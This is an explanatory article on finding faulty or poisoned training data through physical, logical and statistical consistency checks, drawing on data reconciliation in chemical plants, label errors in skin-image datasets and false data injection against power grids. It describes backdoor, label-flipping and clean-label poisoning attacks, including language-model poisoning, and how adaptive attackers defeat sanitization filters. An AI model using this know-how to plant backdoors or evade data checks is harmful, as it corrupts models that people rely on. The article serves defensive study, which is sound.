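# Detecting corrupted or poisoned training data by checking physical and logical consistency

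## Faulty readings, wrong labels and poisoned examples

Consistency checking means testing data against relations that correct data must satisfy. In the early 1960s, chemical engineers began adjusting plant measurements so that the mass entering a process matched the mass leaving it. Refineries, oil fields and power stations now use the method to find faulty instruments. Machine-learning datasets also contain wrong values and wrong labels, and some may contain examples that somebody planted to change what a model learns. How well the engineers' method works on these datasets depends on the kind of error, and most of all on whether the person who caused it knew about the check.

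Byron Station, a nuclear plant in Illinois, calculates its reactors' power from the flow of feedwater, the water pumped into its steam generators. The feedwater flows through a common pipe that divides into four branches, each with an ultrasonic flow meter, so the branch flows must add up to the flow in the common pipe. In August 2003, engineers compared the four branch meters on Unit 1 with another meter on the common pipe, and the totals did not match. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event Notification Report for September 2, 2003*, the unit may have run about 1.5% above its licensed power, because the plant was using the branch meters to correct its other flow instruments.

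Fitzpatrick17k is a public training dataset of 16,577 photographs of skin conditions, each labeled with a diagnosis. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, compared every photograph with every other and found 93 nearly identical pairs with different diagnoses, some of them exact copies. One picture is unlikely to show two different diseases, so at least one diagnosis in each pair is probably wrong, but the comparison alone doesn't show which. Similarly, at least one of Byron's meters had to be wrong unless the pipe was leaking, but comparing them didn't show which.

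In both cases people tested data against a constraint, a relation that correct data must satisfy. The residual is the amount by which the data miss the constraint. The test was possible only because of redundancy. There was more information than needed to determine the value, so an error could show up as disagreement.

### Errors by accident and errors by design

Each photograph in such a collection is a training example. Its features are the model's input, such as the pixels of a picture or a patient's age and blood pressure. Its label is the answer the model should learn to give. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that in supervised learning an algorithm receives labeled examples and adjusts a model to minimize a loss function, which measures how far the model's answers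 are from the labels. (A language model learns mostly from raw text, where the next word serves as the label.) The algorithm has no other source for the correct answer, so if a picture of psoriasis is labeled "eczema", the model is trained to answer "eczema".

Data can be wrong even when no one is at fault. A working meter's readings scatter around the true flow. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024), a paper on dividing up an oil field's output among its wells, models this as y = y* + e, where y is the reading, y* the true value and e random noise with an average of zero. Averaging many readings cancels out the noise but not a systematic error. If the meter has drifted, every reading also carries some bias b, and the average of a thousand readings will be close to y* + b. Engineers call a discrepancy a gross error when it is too large to be ordinary noise.

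Labels can also be wrong by accident. Northcutt and colleagues (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in the test sets of ten popular datasets, had people check them, and estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%. For Fitzpatrick17k, two dermatologists examined 504 of the images and judged 3.4% of them mislabeled and only 69.0% clearly diagnostic of the disease named. Labeling errors need not be random. An annotator who confuses two rashes will tend to confuse them every time, so the errors are more like those of a biased meter.

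In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies training examples. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classes this as an availability attack if the aim is to make the model worse overall, and as an integrity attack if the aim is to change its answers only in chosen cases.

Label flipping is the crudest way to poison training data. For example, someone labels a batch of melanoma photographs as harmless moles, and the model learns to miss melanomas. The photographs are genuine, but a dermatologist who looked through the batch would immediately see that the labels are wrong.

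A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger. In BadNets, which Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first attack of this type, the attacker puts a small patch on some training images and relabels them as a chosen class, so the model learns to associate the patch with that class. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) points out that the model can still behave normally on inputs without the patch. When it does, its score on an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the backdoor.

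Clean-label poisoning uses altered examples with correct labels. An attacker might slightly change a photograph of a mole, choosing the changes for their effect on training, while the label still correctly reads "mole". This method is useful to attackers who can't control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a platform that collects threats, but antivirus software assigns the label. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, notes that such examples pass inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label.

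*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes label flipping from clean-label poisoning by using two limits on the attacker. The attacker may change an example's features by at most ε and its label by at most ν. Label flipping is the case ε = 0, and clean-label poisoning is the case ν = 0. Checking whether the label fits the picture can't detect an attack with ν = 0, even if it works well on honest mistakes.

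### What the attacker can reach and what the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues treat an attacker's access and knowledge separately. An attacker with access to the training data may or may not control the labels. A backdoor attack also requires some control over the finished model's inputs, since someone must put the trigger in an input. Other attackers can alter the training code, and some can only query the model and read its answers.

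Attackers can get at training data fairly easily because many large collections are lists of web addresses. *SAGE* cites a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, by buying expired domains on its list. A small number of planted documents can be enough to poison a language model.

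Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the model's architecture and settings, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the data. These terms don't specify whether the attacker knows the defense. An adaptive attacker knows it and shapes the data to pass it.

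An attacker can succeed even without knowing the defense. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested an attacker who knew the data and the model and tried only to be inconspicuous. The poison got past existing defenses for regression models (models that predict a number), and in some cases the defended model did worse than an unprotected one.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume that the attacker knows the defender's whole algorithm. They acknowledge that this may seem generous to the attacker, but note that relying on secrecy is poor security practice and that a determined attacker can often work out the details anyway. The assumption is easier to justify for checks based on physics, because laws such as conservation of mass are public knowledge.

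### Four kinds of check

Byron's test relied on a physical law, conservation of mass. The residual, which was the flow in the common pipe minus the sum of the branch flows, should have been close to zero. Every meter has some noise, so statistical tests on the mass balance determine how large a residual to accept.

Where no conservation law applies, a **logical rule** can identify faulty values instead. The Pima Indians Diabetes Dataset records eight features for each of 768 women, and some entries give a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, which is impossible in a living patient. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026), which used the data to predict diabetes, treated zeros in five of the columns as biologically invalid and recoded them as missing. A zero in the pregnancies column can be correct, so someone who understands the columns has to write the rule.

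**Agreement between independent sources** works like a second opinion. The dermatologists who reviewed Fitzpatrick17k provided one, and so, by accident, did whoever labeled the same photograph twice. The sources must be independent because if one annotator copied a wrong diagnosis from another, the two labels would agree, but that agreement would not show that the diagnosis is correct.

The last kind relies on **statistical regularity** and flags examples that differ from the bulk of the dataset. Removing such examples before training is called data sanitization. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe the intuition that poison that looks just like clean data should not change the model much, so effective poison should look different. One filter in their study computes ‖x − μ_y‖, the distance between an example's features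 x and the average μ_y of all examples with the same label y, and discards examples for which this distance is too large. Another trains a model on the full dataset and discards the examples that the model fits badly.

The defender estimates μ_y from the data under suspicion, so an attacker who adds enough examples can shift the average and make the filter measure from the wrong point. Steinhardt and colleagues studied this problem with a model that tells handwritten ones from sevens. They first gave the filter the true averages, which no real defender has. With poison amounting to 30% of the clean data, they showed that test error would stay below about 7%, given some assumptions about the dataset. When the filter used averages from the poisoned data instead, their attack drove the error to 40%. They could still certify the model as resilient with 5% poison or less, so the weakness grows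 with the share of the data that an attacker controls.

An attacker who adds rows to a dataset cannot change conservation of mass, a sound logical rule, or an outside source they have not tampered with. However, a law or rule constrains only a few properties of an example and leaves the attacker free to manipulate the rest, whereas a statistical filter can cover all of them.

### Noticing, locating, correcting

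It took well over a year to trace the source of Byron's faulty readings. *Unexplained differences between Byron and Braidwood* (January 2002), an internal report by Exelon, the plant's operator, recorded that numerous readings that depend on flow were 1.5–2.5% higher at Byron Unit 1 than at Braidwood Unit 1, a similar reactor. The comparison revealed a problem but did not identify a faulty instrument, or even which plant had the problem.

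Hills (2003), *Public Meeting to Discuss Operation Above the Licensed Thermal Power Limits*, reproduces Exelon's slides, which give the rest of the account. In March 2002 Exelon's staff and the meter's vendor compared the common pipe with the branches and concluded that the meters were working as designed. In August 2003 the comparison fell outside the statistical allowance. This time the engineers also saw signal noise on some of the branch meters and none on the common pipe, which allowed them to locate the fault. They reset the ultrasonic correction factors to 1, in effect ignoring those meters, and cut the unit's power. Braidwood Unit 1 passed the same comparison.

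Noticing, locating and correcting an error are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *Flow Fusion*, written by employees of the company that sells the system it describes, gives an example from an oil field off Norway. Each well there had three estimates of its oil flow, one from a physical meter and two from software. In spring 2021, one of the software estimates for a well kept dropping to zero while the well was open and producing. The bad values pulled the best overall estimate toward them, so the test for faulty estimates flagged the sound ones too. The test had found the right well, but the engineers needed extra logic to identify which estimate was faulty.

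Correcting inconsistent data can make it worse. *HoloClean* (Rekatsinas, Chu and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system for repairing databases, gives an example from Chicago's food inspections. Of three records for one business, one gave its zip code as 60608 and two gave 60609, breaking a rule that each business has one zip code. A standard repair changes as few entries as possible, so it replaces 60608 with 60609. A separate list of Chicago addresses shows that 60608 was correct, so the repaired records satisfy the rule but all three have the wrong zip code.

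### Measuring a check

The detection rate of a check, or recall, is the share of bad examples that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad, and is the measure that matters to people who review the flags by hand.

Precision depends heavily on how common the errors are. Suppose a check catches 90% of bad examples and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and 3,300 of 100,000 labels are wrong. It flags 2,970 bad examples and 4,835 good ones, so its precision is 38%. If the only bad examples are instead 100 that an attacker planted, the same check catches 90 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so its precision falls below 2%.

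High precision is little guide to what a check missed. When Abhishek and colleagues looked for duplicate photographs, their software flagged 1,425 pairs at its strictest setting, and a reviewer confirmed 1,402 of them, a precision of 98.4%. A second program later found 19 more duplicate pairs that fell below even the first program's looser setting. Computing a detection rate requires knowing all the bad examples, which is rarely possible in a real dataset, so experimenters plant errors and count how many the check finds.

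Repairs can be scored the same way, and they tend to score worse. Rekatsinas and colleagues cite combinations of detection methods that reached a precision above 0.6 and a detection rate above 0.8 on several real datasets. The existing repair methods they tested had an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of those two measures) below 0.35. Their own system, which combines rules, outside data and statistics, scored above 0.8.

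All of these measures assume that errors arise without regard to the check, but an adaptive attacker designs examples to pass it. In the same check, an accidental error has a 10% chance of passing and a good example has a 95% chance, so a pass cuts the odds that an example is bad to about a tenth. If an adaptive attacker submits only examples that pass, a poisoned example has a 100% chance of passing, compared with 95% for a good one, so a pass makes poison very slightly more likely. A defender who measured the 90% detection rate on honest mistakes or known attacks has not measured how the check performs against an adaptive attacker. Steinhardt and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot establish this, because the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless and a defense that stops every known attack may fail against a new one.

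## How conservation laws expose a faulty measurement

Conditions in a plant are close to ideal for a consistency check, because instruments usually go wrong by accident and mass is conserved whatever the meters read. Even so, a check often reveals an error without locating it, and chemical engineers have worked out precisely when that happens. They use data reconciliation, which adjusts the readings as little as possible to satisfy the constraints, and gross error detection, which tests whether the readings miss the constraints by more than noise can explain.

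### Adjusting the readings

Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out the model for a plant that is running steadily. It is the model already described for oil wells, y = y* + e, except that y is now a list of readings, one for each meter. In the simplest case the true flows y* satisfy

A y* = 0

where the matrix A has one row for each balance and one column for each stream. An entry is +1 if the stream enters that part of the plant, −1 if it leaves and 0 if it does neither, so multiplying a row by the flows gives inflow minus outflow. The covariance matrix Σ of the errors has each meter's variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation) on the diagonal. The other entries measure how far the errors of two meters tend to move together.

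The reconciled values ŷ are the ones that satisfy A ŷ = 0 and make (y − ŷ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − ŷ) as small as possible. If the meters err independently, this expression is the sum of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / σᵢ² over all the meters, so moving a precise reading costs more than moving a noisy one by the same amount. Kuehn and Davidson solved the problem for linear constraints in 1961, in the paper that Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation* treats as the start of the field. The answer is a single formula:

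ŷ = y − Σ Aᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹ A y

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The product A y lists the imbalances, the amounts by which the raw readings violate each balance. A Σ Aᵀ is the covariance those imbalances would have if noise were their only cause, and multiplying by its inverse puts them on a common scale. Σ Aᵀ then distributes the correction among the meters, with more of it going to the noisier ones.

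Suppose three meters in series on one pipe read 100, 107 and 101, each with a standard deviation of 1. The same flow passes through all three, so the first flow minus the second must be zero, and so must the second minus the third. The readings instead give imbalances of −7 and 6. Because the meters are equally precise, the formula reduces to the average of the three readings, and the reconciled flow is 102.67 at every meter.

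With three accurate meters, averaging would reduce the standard deviation from 1 to 0.58, but here it makes the estimate worse. If the first and third meters are right, the flow is about 100.5 and the second meter reads 6.5 too high. A third of that error ends up in the reconciled flow, which is now 2.17 too high, while the two good readings were each off by only 0.5. *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection* (Özyurt and Pike, 2004) calls this "smearing". Least squares is especially prone to it because it penalizes the square of each adjustment, so one large error can shift the estimate by any amount.

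### Three tests for a gross error

The global test asks whether the imbalances, taken all together, are too large to be noise. Writing w for the imbalances A y, it computes

χ² = wᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹ w

If the errors are normally distributed and none is gross, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are independent balances. In the three-meter example, which has two balances, the statistic is 28.67. Noise alone would push it above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so there is almost certainly a gross error somewhere.

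The global test doesn't locate the error. In 1965 Ripps proposed locating it by treating suspect readings as unmeasured and recalculating the statistic. Dropping one of the three meters leaves one balance, for which the 5% limit is 3.84. Only dropping the second meter brings the statistic below that limit.

| Meter | Reading | Residual (reading minus 102.67) | Standardized residual | Global statistic without this meter |
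|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | −2.67 | −3.27 | 18.0 |
| Second | 107 | 4.33 | 5.31 | 0.5 |
| Third | 101 | −1.67 | −2.04 | 24.5 |

Each node, meaning a unit or junction in the plant, has its own balance. The nodal test checks each balance separately by dividing its imbalance by the standard deviation expected from noise. Reilly and Carpani proposed the test in 1963, and Mah, Stanley and Downing arrived at it independently in 1976. In the example the two scores are −4.95 and 4.24, and both balances fail. The second meter is the natural suspect because it is the only one in both balances. Mah, Stanley and Downing turned this reasoning into an algorithm that searches a network of pipes for streams that could explain the failed balances. They simulated a network of 32 nodes and 61 streams, according to the abstract reproduced by Greg Stanley and Associates. Reconciliation cut the total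 absolute error by 42 to 60%, depending on how many streams had meters, and the nodal test appeared to work for gross errors of 20% or more.

Mah and Tamhane's measurement test, published in 1982, scores each meter instead. If aᵢ is the column of A belonging to meter i, the score is

zᵢ = aᵢᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹ w / √(aᵢᵀ (A Σ Aᵀ)⁻¹ aᵢ)

For meters that err independently, this score is the residual divided by its own standard deviation, which is 0.82 in the example. Testing more meters gives noise more chances to raise a false alarm, so the limit has to rise with the number of meters. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, Tamhane and Mah put a probability of ½{1 − 0.95^(1/n)} in each tail of the normal distribution for n meters. That gives a limit of 2.39 for three meters, compared with 1.96 for one. The second meter fails by a wide margin, but the first meter also fails, with a score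 of −3.27 that is entirely due to the second meter's error.

This test is, in one sense, optimal for finding a single gross error. The ranking of the scores is more useful than the list of failures. The second meter has the largest score, and removing it makes the other two agree.

The three tests can disagree, as they do in a small example that Tamhane and Mah take from Ripps. Two streams enter a process unit and two leave it. Each carries the same three chemicals in known proportions, so there is one balance for each chemical. The global statistic is 8.46, above its limit of 7.81. The measurement test has a limit of 2.49 and gives the four meters scores of −1.08, 2.73, −2.62 and −0.13, which points to the second and third. But the three nodal scores are 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26, so every balance passes.

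Tamhane and Mah attribute this to the errors in the second and third readings, one on an incoming stream and the other on an outgoing stream, roughly canceling. The meter on the fourth stream also contributes. Its standard deviation is four times that of the next noisiest meter, and it accounts for between 63% and 95% of the noise variance in each balance, so only a very large imbalance stands out. Subtracting 3.5 times the third balance from the first removes the fourth stream and its noise, and the result is 2.6 standard deviations from zero. The global and measurement tests account for such combinations of balances because they use the whole matrix A Σ Aᵀ, while the nodal test uses only its diagonal.

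Dropping readings in groups to find the faulty ones can be misleading. In this example, dropping the second or third reading alone brings the statistic below its limit, while dropping the first alone leaves it at 7.30, well above. Yet among all the pairs, dropping the first and third gives the lowest statistic, 0.15. Choosing the pair with the lowest statistic would therefore discard the first reading with no other evidence against it. To avoid this, engineers usually drop readings one at a time, then try groups only among those that made a difference.

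### Meters that share a score

Tamhane and Mah also consider Ripps's example if the engineers knew only that total inflow equals total outflow. All four meters would then get the same score, 0.625. Their scores would be equal whatever the readings and however precise the meters, because the engineers would have only one imbalance to go on, and an error of the right size in any of the four meters could have produced it.

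In this case the single balance doesn't even reveal the problem that the three balances exposed, since 0.625 is well within the limit of 1.96. The noise in the total balance has a standard deviation of 0.208, nearly all of it from the fourth meter. An error in the second meter would have to reach about 0.41, eight times that meter's own standard deviation, to have a 50% chance of triggering an alarm.

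Byron's feedwater check had the same form, with five meters and one balance, so the engineers there needed other evidence to locate the fault.

Tamhane and Mah prove that, once the balances have been combined to eliminate unmetered flows, two meters always get scores of the same size if and only if their columns in A are proportional. In a pipe network, this happens whenever two streams connect the same two nodes, counting everything outside the plant as one node. The remedy is to add constraints, usually balances on individual chemicals or elements as well as total mass, until no two columns are proportional.

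Sometimes knowledge of a different kind breaks the tie. Tamhane and Mah work through an ammonia plant in which nitrogen and hydrogen react, a separator takes out the ammonia, and most of the leftover gas returns to the reactor. The global statistic is 15.78, against a limit of 9.49. The two hydrogen meters, one on the feed and one on the gas leaving the separator, share the top score of 3.92. Dropping either one reduces the statistic to 0.29, so the balances can't decide between them. But without the separator reading, the reconciled hydrogen flow there is −273 moles a second, and gas can't flow backward out of the separator. Without the feed reading, the feed is 98 moles a second instead of the 89 on the meter, and all the other flows are plausible. A logical rule, that flows can't be negative, therefore picks out the feed meter where the conservation laws could not. (The nitrogen feed meter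 remained under suspicion as well.)

### Readings that cannot be checked

Few plants have a meter on every stream. Greg Stanley and Associates credits Stanley and Mah (1981) with the first rigorous definitions of what the meters in a steadily running plant can determine. A flow is observable if the available readings and constraints fix its value uniquely. A reading of a flow is redundant if the other readings and the constraints would still fix that value without it.

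A reading can be checked only if it is redundant, meaning that its value can also be calculated from other readings. Suppose that after the third meter in the earlier example the pipe splits into two branches, and only one of them has a meter. Whether that meter reads 40 or 60, the flow in the other branch is calculated by subtracting the reading from the total, so the balance at the split always holds exactly. The reading's residual is therefore always zero, and any error in it passes in full into the estimate for the other branch. The zero residual means only that there was nothing to check the reading against, and the same problem arises for a training label when there is no independent source to compare it with.

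To find such readings in a larger plant, engineers combine balances so that the unmetered flows drop out. If an unmetered pipe joins two units, they draw a boundary around both and write one balance for the pair. Tamhane and Mah do this for a network with ten metered and six unmetered streams, which reduces ten balances to five. The first meter's reading appears in none of the five, so no test based on them can detect an error in it. Three of the six unmetered flows cannot be calculated either, because they form a closed loop and any amount of extra flow could circulate around it without upsetting a balance.

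The number of spare constraints matters more than the total. The ammonia plant has 17 constraints but also 13 unknown quantities, which leaves four spare constraints to test eight readings. Three of the 17 follow from the plant venting the same fraction of the nitrogen, hydrogen and argon in its leftover gas. When Tamhane and Mah left those three out, only one spare constraint remained. The global statistic fell from 15.78 to 0.08, and the faulty data passed all three tests. The only remaining sign of trouble was an estimated hydrogen flow of −4.18 moles a second through the vent.

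A plant model can have many equations but provide few independent checks on the measurements. Özyurt and Pike model a sulfuric acid plant in Louisiana with 761 equations, which relate 43 measured quantities and 732 unmeasured ones. Determining the state of the plant takes 14 of the measurements, which leaves 29 independent checks.

### When the balance itself is wrong

The tests assume that A y* = 0 is true. Lou, Willsky and Verghese (1985) point out in *Optimally Robust Redundancy Relations for Failure Detection in Uncertain Systems* that all failure detection methods rely on redundancy, so no method is more reliable than the relations that supply it. Mass is conserved, but the list of places where it can enter, leave or collect may be incomplete.

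A leak is the most obvious way for the balance itself to be wrong. If the three readings were rearranged to 107, 101 and 100 in the direction of flow, the global statistic would still be 28.67, and the first meter would now have the largest score. That meter may be reading too high, but the numbers would be the same if all three meters were correct and about six units were leaking out between the first and second. In the original order, a leak was a poor explanation because the readings rose from 100 to 107 before falling again, and a leak can't add fluid to a pipe. So whether the tests can separate a bad meter from a bad balance depends on where in the network the fault is.

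If a balance fails and the 1976 algorithm finds no faulty stream measurement to explain it, the algorithm attributes the imbalance to a leak, a buildup of material or a mistake in the constraint. This works only when the errors in the streams around a node don't cancel. Tamhane and Mah wanted a combination of nodal and measurement tests that would reliably distinguish measurement errors from leaks, but thought it possible only under very restrictive assumptions.

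An unsteady process can also cause an imbalance. If 100 units an hour flow into a tank and 94 flow out because the tank is filling, the steady-state balance is off by 6 even though both meters are right. When the tank has a level gauge, the 1976 paper corrects for this by treating the change in level as one more stream. Almasy (1994), in *Measurement Data Analysis*, gives the general form as a dynamic balance, in which net inflow over a period must equal the change in inventory. The starting inventory is itself an estimate, however, and any error in it carries over into the next period. Almasy therefore tracks the imbalance and its uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a changing quantity through noisy readings. In an unsteady process, sudden changes in the inputs and faults in valves or pumps can also explain an imbalance, which makes its source harder to identify.

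The noise estimate Σ is an assumption too. If the three meters on the pipe had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the global statistic would be 3.19 instead of 28.67, and the same readings would pass. Engineers usually estimate Σ from the plant's own records. Tamhane and Mah warn that successive readings are generally correlated, and that the best way to estimate Σ from correlated readings was far from clear.

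### How often the tests find the fault

Engineers measure the tests' performance by simulation. They start with flows that balance, then add noise to every reading and gross errors to some. Iordache, Mah and Tamhane did this for the measurement test in 1985, varying the size of the error, the precision of the meters, the position of the faulty meter, the size of the network and how close the columns of A came to being proportional.

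In the three-meter example, a larger bias in one meter is easier to detect, but it also makes the good meters more likely to fail the test. A bias of b shifts the faulty meter's score by 0.82b on average and each good meter's score by 0.41b in the other direction. With the limit at 2.39, the test flags the faulty meter about 52% of the time when the bias is 3 and about 95% of the time when it is 5. Each good meter has a 36% chance of failing at a bias of 5 and a 95% chance at a bias of 10.

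One response is to remove the reading with the largest score, reconcile the rest and repeat until everything passes. Another is to replace the squared penalty with one that grows more slowly for large residuals. Özyurt and Pike test several such penalties, including one derived from the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but makes extreme values far more likely. Applying this penalty to the three meters, with the setting they use, changes the estimated flow from 102.67 to 100.98, so the bad reading still has some influence, but far less.

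*Gross error detection and data reconciliation in steam‐metering systems* (Serth and Heenan, 1986) introduced several detection algorithms and compared them with published ones in simulations of an industrial steam network with 28 meters and 12 balances. The network became a standard test case. Özyurt and Pike reran it with newer methods, making about a quarter of the readings wrong by 10 to 100% of their true values. They also simulated the sulfuric acid plant and a system of four heat exchangers, using at least 500 runs for each method. The table gives the share of gross errors each method found and, in parentheses, the average number of good readings it wrongly flagged per run.

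| Simulated system | Least squares | Iterative measurement test | Cauchy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam network, 28 meters | 76% (7.6) | 68% (1.4) | 72% (2.3) |
| Heat exchangers, 16 meters | 47% (2.1) | 25% (0.9) | 35% (0.8) |
| Sulfuric acid plant, 43 meters | 88% (6.7) | 84% (3.1) | 89% (4.9) |

On the steam network, least squares found the most errors. A typical run had about seven bad readings, and least squares flagged about five of them along with nearly eight good ones, for a precision of about 41%. The iterative test found nearly five, with a precision of about 78%. An engineer who has to send someone to inspect every flagged meter would probably prefer the iterative test. The iterative test took seven rounds of calculation on average, while the Cauchy penalty performed almost as well in one.

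The comparison is somewhat unfair to least squares. Özyurt and Pike drew half the ordinary noise from the Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. Some of the readings they scored as false alarms were therefore probably far from the truth, even without a planted gross error.

These percentages depend on the system being measured as well as the method. On the heat exchangers, the iterative test found only a quarter of the errors, and reconciliation reduced the total error in the readings by an average of 3%, compared with 56% on the steam network. A different penalty, which treats the data as a mixture of ordinary readings and much noisier ones, found 61% of the errors on the heat exchangers with only 0.6 false alarms per run. But on the steam network, that penalty produced more than twice as many false alarms as the iterative test.

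Methods that learn what normal readings look like can also compete with the classical tests. *A comparative study of anomaly detection methods for gross error detection problems* (Dobos, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared machine-learning anomaly detectors with five statistical tests. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside it, did best on accuracy, F1 score and the share of gross errors found.

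The simulations by Özyurt and Pike placed gross errors at random, and random errors seldom cancel in every balance at once. Almasy recommends ignoring the possibility of two independent gross errors at once, because this is extremely rare in a well-maintained plant. That is reasonable for instruments that fail by accident. However, Almasy also notes that balancing can detect only errors that affect a balance. Someone who falsifies several readings together can choose errors that affect none.

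## False readings that satisfy the conservation laws

Residual tests catch a faulty meter because its readings contradict those of the other meters, which the fault doesn't affect. Someone who falsifies data can change the other readings too. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, worked out which sets of false readings no residual test can detect, and called the technique false data injection.

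### Why the residual doesn't move

The control center of a power grid estimates the state of the network from its meters. In the simplified linear model that Liu and colleagues use, the state x lists the voltage angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) at every bus, a junction where power lines meet. The power on a line is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends. Meters record the power on the lines and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus, so the readings z satisfy

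z = H x + e

where e is noise and each row of H gives what one meter would read in a given state. This is the plant model in another form. Instead of listing the balances, A y* = 0, grid engineers write the true readings as H x, which satisfy every balance whatever the state, so A H = 0.

The control center estimates the state from the readings z by weighted least squares, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW z, where W contains the reciprocal of each meter's variance. It raises an alarm if the residual z − H x̂ is too large.

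Suppose an attacker adds a = H c to the readings. These are exactly the changes the meters would show if the state had really moved by c. By the formula, the estimate changes by (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH c, which is just c. The new residual is therefore

(z + H c) − H (x̂ + c) = z − H x̂

which is the old one. If the readings passed before, they still pass, and the estimate is now wrong by c, which can be as large as the attacker likes. Lowering the alarm threshold makes no difference. The global, nodal and measurement tests all fail in the same way, because they start from the imbalances A y, and A (y + H c) = A y.

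In the earlier example, three meters on one pipe read 100, 107 and 101. If an attacker adds 7 to every reading, the meters show 107, 114 and 108. The imbalances are still −7 and 6 and the global statistic is still 28.67, so these checks can't detect the added 7. The engineers find the bad second meter and remove it as before. The remaining two meters then give a flow of about 107.5, when the true flow is about 100.5. If the second meter had been healthy and read 100, the statistic would have been 0.67 both before and after the attack, and there would have been no alarm.

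### How many meters an attacker needs

On the pipe, an attacker has to falsify every meter. Liu and colleagues simulated five standard test networks and found that having many spare meters does not make a large grid much safer. The largest network has 300 buses and 1,122 meters for 299 unknown angles, which leaves 823 spare readings. In most cases, an attacker could shift one chosen angle by falsifying at most 10 meters, and 4 were enough at the weakest point of each network.

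The numbers are small because a change in one bus's angle affects only the meters around that bus. If a bus sits at the end of a single line, its angle affects four readings: its own power, its neighbor's power, and the readings at the two ends of the line. A bus with three neighbors has ten such readings. The hundreds of other meters would show the same values whether or not the angle had really changed, so they provide no evidence against the falsification.

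An attacker who can't choose which meters to control needs many more than one who can. With a random 30% of the meters, an attacker could falsify some readings undetectably about 60% of the time in the 300-bus network but only about 10% of the time in a 118-bus network. The attacker had to control more than 70% of the meters to have a better than 60% chance of shifting one particular angle. Shifting ten chosen angles at once took between 55 and 140 well-placed meters in the 300-bus network.

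All of these attacks were simulated, and they assume a capable attacker. In the journal version of the paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) call the requirements strong. The attacker must know the network's current connections, which change often because of maintenance and outages and are normally known only inside the control center. The attacker must also alter readings from several meters, many of them in guarded substations. Experienced operators may notice a problem that the software fails to detect. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate for large grids, so an attack based on it may have less effect there.

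However, the attacker doesn't need to match H c exactly. The control center tolerates some residual because of noise, and Liu and colleagues show that an attacker can use this tolerance to introduce errors even where a perfect falsification is impossible. Later work has tried to reduce the knowledge an attacker needs. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment for Detection of Low-Magnitude False Data Injection* (2026) cites several papers on "blind" attacks, which approximate the network's structure, and a 2025 paper on attacks with minimal network information.

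False readings that satisfy the conservation laws are much harder to insert into a power grid than into a training set. Someone attacking a grid has to tamper with several guarded meters at once, but someone who contributes a record to a dataset usually supplies every value in it. If the record lists the flows into and out of a chemical reactor, the contributor can invent flows that balance. A mass balance can still catch honest mistakes and careless fabrications, but passing it does not show that a record is genuine.

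### Meters the attacker can't reach

One defense is to protect some of the meters. The attacker then needs a change of state c that leaves every protected reading unchanged. If the protected meters determine the whole state by themselves, the only such change is c = 0, so no undetectable falsification exists. Determining the whole state of the 300-bus network takes at least 299 well-chosen meters, about a quarter of the total.

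Protecting one meter on the pipe is enough to defend against false readings, but only if the engineers know which meter to trust when the alarm sounds. Suppose the meters read 100, 100 and 101, the second is protected, and an attacker adds 7 to the other two. The readings become 107, 100 and 108, and the global statistic jumps to 38. But the second meter has the largest residual, so engineers who follow the usual procedure of removing the most suspicious reading would discard the only one the attacker didn't change. The two false readings would then agree well enough to pass.

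Another defense is to add independent measurements. Grid engineers, for example, have used phasor measurement units to verify readings that previously had no check. But an attacker can falsify new instruments too, so they help only if they are harder to reach than the others. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, argue that redundant sensors in industrial plants protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because related sensors usually share a location and protection, and often a supplier.

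Any estimator can also fail if too many sensors are corrupted. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 result by Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi that a resilient estimator can recover the state exactly if the attacker has corrupted fewer than half of the sensors and the remaining sensors still determine the state. With three meters on a pipe, an estimator can reject one false reading because the other two match, but if two meters give the same false reading, it can reject the correct one instead.

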